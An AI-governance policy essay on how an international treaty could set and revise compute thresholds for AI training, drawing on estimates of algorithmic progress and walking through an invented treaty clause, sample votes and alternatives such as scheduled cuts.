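The usual figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper that used data on 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. It starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of training data. It then lets the effective value of both grow exponentially over time and estimates the growth rates from the data. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the 2024 paper found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate is now mostly of historical interest, because its data stop in 2023 and it covers only pre-training, the main training run.

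Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central estimate of about sixfold. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe but differ in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed to reach a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

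This result is very sensitive to k. The original Llama family gives a fivefold fall, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to discard it. They also assumed that progress is equally fast at every scale because they had too little data to test this. A treaty would need the rate at around 10^25 FLOP, which could differ.

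The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lead author of the treaty proposal with a ban at 10^24 FLOP. Scher studied "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after the first model reaches it. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, he drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a median fall of sixteenfold a year and a weighted average of about sixtyfold, with weights Scher chose by judgement.

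The slopes of the individual lines vary widely, and the full post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives falls from twofold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another. A critic in the comments argued that the result depended on two models that used unusually large amounts of compute. Scher removed them, and the median stayed at sixteenfold while the average fell to 44-fold. The critic conceded that point but still thought the method unreliable. Even so, they expected the compute needed for one score to fall almost thirteenfold in the year to September 2026.

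A threshold meant to cover a known dangerous capability must account for how soon a developer could reach that capability with less compute, so it needs a catch-up rate. Catch-up often relies on distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that researchers typically count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. If a treaty also counts the larger model's compute, as the EU's guidelines do, most of that saving disappears. The right rate for such a treaty is therefore probably lower than Scher's figures, though still well above threefold. Epoch AI's best guess, for all kinds of training compute, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

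An average rate also hides large differences between developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models and found that progress shared across the industry reduced compute needs 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. But the smallest training run that reached one modest test score shrank 50-fold among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. They also found that a single company could train two models whose efficiency differed more than fortyfold. Even a perfectly timed threshold would treat those two models alike if they used the same compute.

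### An invented treaty and its clause

Suppose a treaty has 60 parties and requires developers to report any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Eight of the parties, the "hosts", have most of the world's large computing clusters. The treaty contains this clause:

> 1. The parties may revise the reporting threshold to any value between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. No revision may change it by more than a factor of four.
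> 2. The secretariat shall send each proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that considers it. The parties may adopt the proposed value or any value between it and the current threshold.
> 3. If all efforts at consensus fail, adoption requires two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the hosts voting.
> 4. The depositary shall notify the parties within 30 days. The revision binds every party six months after that notice and applies to training runs under way on that date or begun later.
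> 5. Any other change requires an amendment.

A proposal needs 40 votes if all 60 parties take part.

Paragraph 4 covers training runs already under way because, according to Erben and colleagues, a run typically takes two to six months. If the clause exempted them, a developer could start a run the day before the change and avoid reporting it for half a year. A developer can easily file a report halfway through a run. Lowering a ban threshold would require more lenient treatment of runs under way, since a developer might have to abandon one that had already cost millions.

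### Three votes

In March 2027, the smallest training run that can produce a model with the capability that worries the parties uses 10^25 FLOP. The treaty's expert panel expects this amount to fall by a factor of three each year. Several governments therefore propose lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the secretariat circulates their proposal on 1 March. The parties meet on 1 September. If they adopt the proposal, the depositary notifies them on 1 October and the new threshold takes effect on 1 April 2028, 13 months after circulation.

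**46 parties vote in favour, including five hosts.** The proposal passes with six more votes than it needs and a majority of the eight hosts. It binds the 14 parties that voted against it, including three hosts.

**52 parties vote in favour, including four hosts.** The proposal fails, despite having six more supporters, because four of the eight hosts isn't a majority. If one of the opposing hosts abstained, however, four of the seven hosts voting would be in favour and the proposal would pass.

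A proposal to make developers count the compute their models use to answer questions would fall outside the adjustment clause because it would change what the treaty measures. It would need an amendment even if all 60 parties supported it. The secretariat should say so when it receives the proposal, which would give the supporters six months to redraft it. If the supporters disagree, the treaty should require arbitration, because letting the meeting decide by simple majority would allow 31 parties to widen the clause whenever they liked.

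### The cost of 13 months

If the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of g each year, the amount needed after 13 months is 10^25 / g^(13/12). The table gives this amount for three of the estimates, and the date when it drops below the new threshold of 3 × 10^24.

| Yearly fall | Needed at the vote, 1 September 2027 | Needed at entry into force, 1 April 2028 | New threshold too high from |
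|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 5.8 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Early April 2028 |
| Sixfold | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 | Early November 2027 |
| Sixteenfold | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 | Early August 2027 |

If the rate is threefold a year, the new threshold stays low enough for only a few days. With the unrounded figure of 2.7, it would stay low enough until mid-May. At sixfold, it is about twice as high as it should be when it takes effect. At sixteenfold, it is already too high when the parties vote, and under paragraph 2 they cannot choose a number lower than the one the secretariat circulated. Governments should therefore propose the lowest value they might want by the time of the meeting.

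A threshold also has to last until the next revision. If the next revision takes effect a year later, in April 2029, the compute needed will have fallen to about 10^24 if progress is threefold a year, and to 2.4 × 10^23 if it is sixfold. Even on the slowest of the three estimates, the parties would have to cut the threshold tenfold at once, which the clause doesn't allow. A limit of one fourfold cut a year can't keep up with progress faster than fourfold a year. The drafters should therefore choose the limit based on an assumed rate of progress.

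Over several years, the threshold could fall so far that inspectors could no longer enforce it. Scher and colleagues' proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), estimates that 16 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. The compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10^25 FLOP to that level in 6.3 years if it shrank threefold a year, 3.9 years if sixfold and 2.5 years if sixteenfold. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well, though he concedes that this would be hard to verify, especially in classified programmes.

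### Remedies for delay

The treaty could lower the threshold automatically on a schedule, much as the Montreal Protocol phases out ozone-depleting chemicals. For example, an annex could set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP for 2027, 3.3 × 10^24 for 2028 and 1.1 × 10^24 for 2029. Each cut would take effect unless the parties voted to suspend it. National legislatures would have approved each number when they ratified the treaty, and developers would know the dates years ahead.

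A schedule also shifts the burden of winning a vote to the cut's opponents. In the invented treaty, the cut failed because only four hosts supported it. Under a schedule, it would go ahead unless opponents won 40 votes, including those of five hosts. But the negotiators have to guess the rate of progress. If compute needs fell sixfold a year from January 2027, the 2029 threshold would be about four times too high when it began. If they fell only 1.8-fold a year, it would be almost three times too low and would produce many unneeded reports.

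The treaty could instead set a formula under which its expert panel measures algorithmic progress every year and divides the threshold by the result. This avoids guessing years ahead, but the threshold would depend heavily on how the panel measured progress. The Llama 2 estimate would lower a threshold of 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^24 after a year, while the Llama 3.1 estimate would lower it to 5 × 10^23. Governments would fight over which models the panel used. Prices would be an even worse basis. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of a fixed capability has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, but that includes the effects of cheaper hardware and changes in what companies charge.

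A formula would be more useful for starting the procedure than for replacing it. The secretariat could circulate the panel's result as a proposal every March, so no government would have to take the political risk of proposing a cut.

Drafters could also shorten the six-month wait, as the Montreal Protocol's parties already can under UNEP's text of the treaty. If the invented treaty gave the depositary 14 days to notify the parties and then required a wait of only 60 days, the new threshold would take effect on 14 November 2027 instead of 1 April 2028. That would still be about two weeks late at sixfold progress. If the parties could also meet 60 days after a proposal was circulated, perhaps online, the threshold would take effect on 13 July 2027, which would be in time even at sixteenfold progress.

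These periods would be very tight for national regulators, and governments would have little time to consult anyone before voting. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish projected ranges for future thresholds so that developers can plan their training runs. An international panel could do the same, which would make a 60-day wait fairer to developers but wouldn't help a government whose law requires a longer consultation.

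Under Article III of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty, the head of the treaty's agency could change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. This would be the fastest remedy by far, and it might be the only useful one after a sudden breakthrough. But it would let one official impose a new limit on every party before any of them had voted, and few governments could write a national rule within thirty days. A developer that expected the council to reject the change might also pause a six-month training run and resume it a month later.

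For a reporting threshold, the best combination is probably scheduled cuts, a vote to suspend or deepen them, and a 60-day wait for any change the parties vote for. An emergency power is easier to justify for a ban, where a few months' delay could let a developer train a model the parties can't get rid of afterwards. The power should allow only cuts, and only within the range the parties have ratified.

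### When a threshold should fall, and when it should rise

A threshold tied to a fixed capability has to fall as algorithms improve, which Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) allows for. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise with training compute, which grows fivefold a year for leading language models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If both thresholds start at 10^25 FLOP and algorithms improve sixfold a year, then after one year the threshold for the most advanced models would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the one for a fixed capability would be 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, thirty times lower. Two governments could therefore accept the same expert assessment and propose changes in opposite directions. The treaty should state the purpose of each threshold, and if the parties want to serve both purposes, they need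 two thresholds.

Even a threshold tied to a capability may sometimes need to rise. Erben and colleagues point out that a model can become less risky as society adapts to it, for instance because other AI systems help defend against it. A model that finds flaws in software is most dangerous before companies have used similar models to fix those flaws. The parties might also need to raise the threshold if they had lowered it too far because the panel overestimated algorithmic progress.

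### Should raising it take a larger majority?

The ozone treaty uses the same voting rule to tighten controls and to loosen them, as the parties did when they allowed extra HCFC uses at Quito. A compute treaty has a stronger reason to treat the two differently, because some mistakes would be permanent. Developers lose time and money if a threshold is too low, until the parties correct it, but if a ban threshold is too high, someone may lawfully train a dangerous model. Barnett argues that other states could probably never verify that the model's owner had deleted every copy, since the files for the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte.

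Suppose the invented treaty required three-quarters of the parties, including six of the eight hosts, to raise a threshold. Blocking an increase would then take 16 parties rather than 21, or three hosts rather than four. Similarly, the council in the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty needs a larger majority to grant exemptions from the training limits than to make technical changes.

The case against a higher bar for raising the threshold is that it makes cuts harder to undo. The 46 parties that lowered the threshold in the first trial vote included only five hosts, so they couldn't raise it again even if they all changed their minds. Governments that foresaw this would be more reluctant to vote for a cut, particularly when the evidence was uncertain. The rule could therefore leave the threshold higher than it would be if cuts and increases needed the same majority.

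A larger majority is worth that drawback for a ban but probably not for a reporting threshold, where setting the number too high or too low does little harm. For a ban, the treaty could reduce the reluctance to cut by letting the ordinary majority restore the previous threshold within a year, but only if a new assessment found that the cut had been unnecessary. The parties would also have to treat a vote to suspend a scheduled cut as a vote to raise the threshold. Otherwise a government that couldn't win three-quarters for an increase could get much the same result by winning votes to suspend every cut.

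### When training compute stops tracking risk

A more basic objection is that no amount of training compute corresponds to a fixed level of risk. Developers can now improve a finished model by letting it use more compute on each answer, a method called inference scaling. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which work this way, brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. A lower training threshold would do nothing about an existing model that becomes dangerous because its owner lets it use more compute on each answer.

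Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They warn that compute thresholds would stop working as a preventive tool if developers kept reusing old models and improved them with additional training that used little compute. In 2025, they saw no sign of this, because developers were still rapidly increasing training compute.

Evidence also suggests that large training runs still matter most for new capabilities. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the leading models' performance to training compute. But their data end in March 2025, so they include few of the reasoning models that the objection is mainly about. They also calculated compute from model size and training data, which leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions.

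Distillation is less of a problem for a ban than for a reporting rule. Epoch AI notes that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper without giving access to higher ones. If a ban prevents anyone from training the dangerous large model, nobody can distil it. But once such a model exists and its files are public, anyone can distil it without asking its developer, and the parties to a treaty would struggle even to establish which larger model to count.

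Inference scaling is harder to control through a training threshold. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of it may require large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching under the kind of treaty he favours. But he also says that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on only a few. Much depends on whether a dangerous task takes one copy of the model a few hours or thousands of copies several months, and nobody can know that for a model that doesn't exist yet.

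*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, recommends using a threshold only as a filter, with a mechanism for updating it. That suits a reporting threshold but works less well for a ban, which has to apply before there is a model to test. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but their proposal still relies on FLOP.

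The treaty could at least make the parties notice when the threshold stops working. Its panel could test a sample of models below the threshold each year. If one had the capability the threshold was meant to catch, the panel would report whether the cause was better training, distillation or more compute per answer. The parties could respond to better training by voting to lower the threshold. If the cause was more compute per answer, they would need an amendment, and the treaty could require them to start negotiating one within six months.
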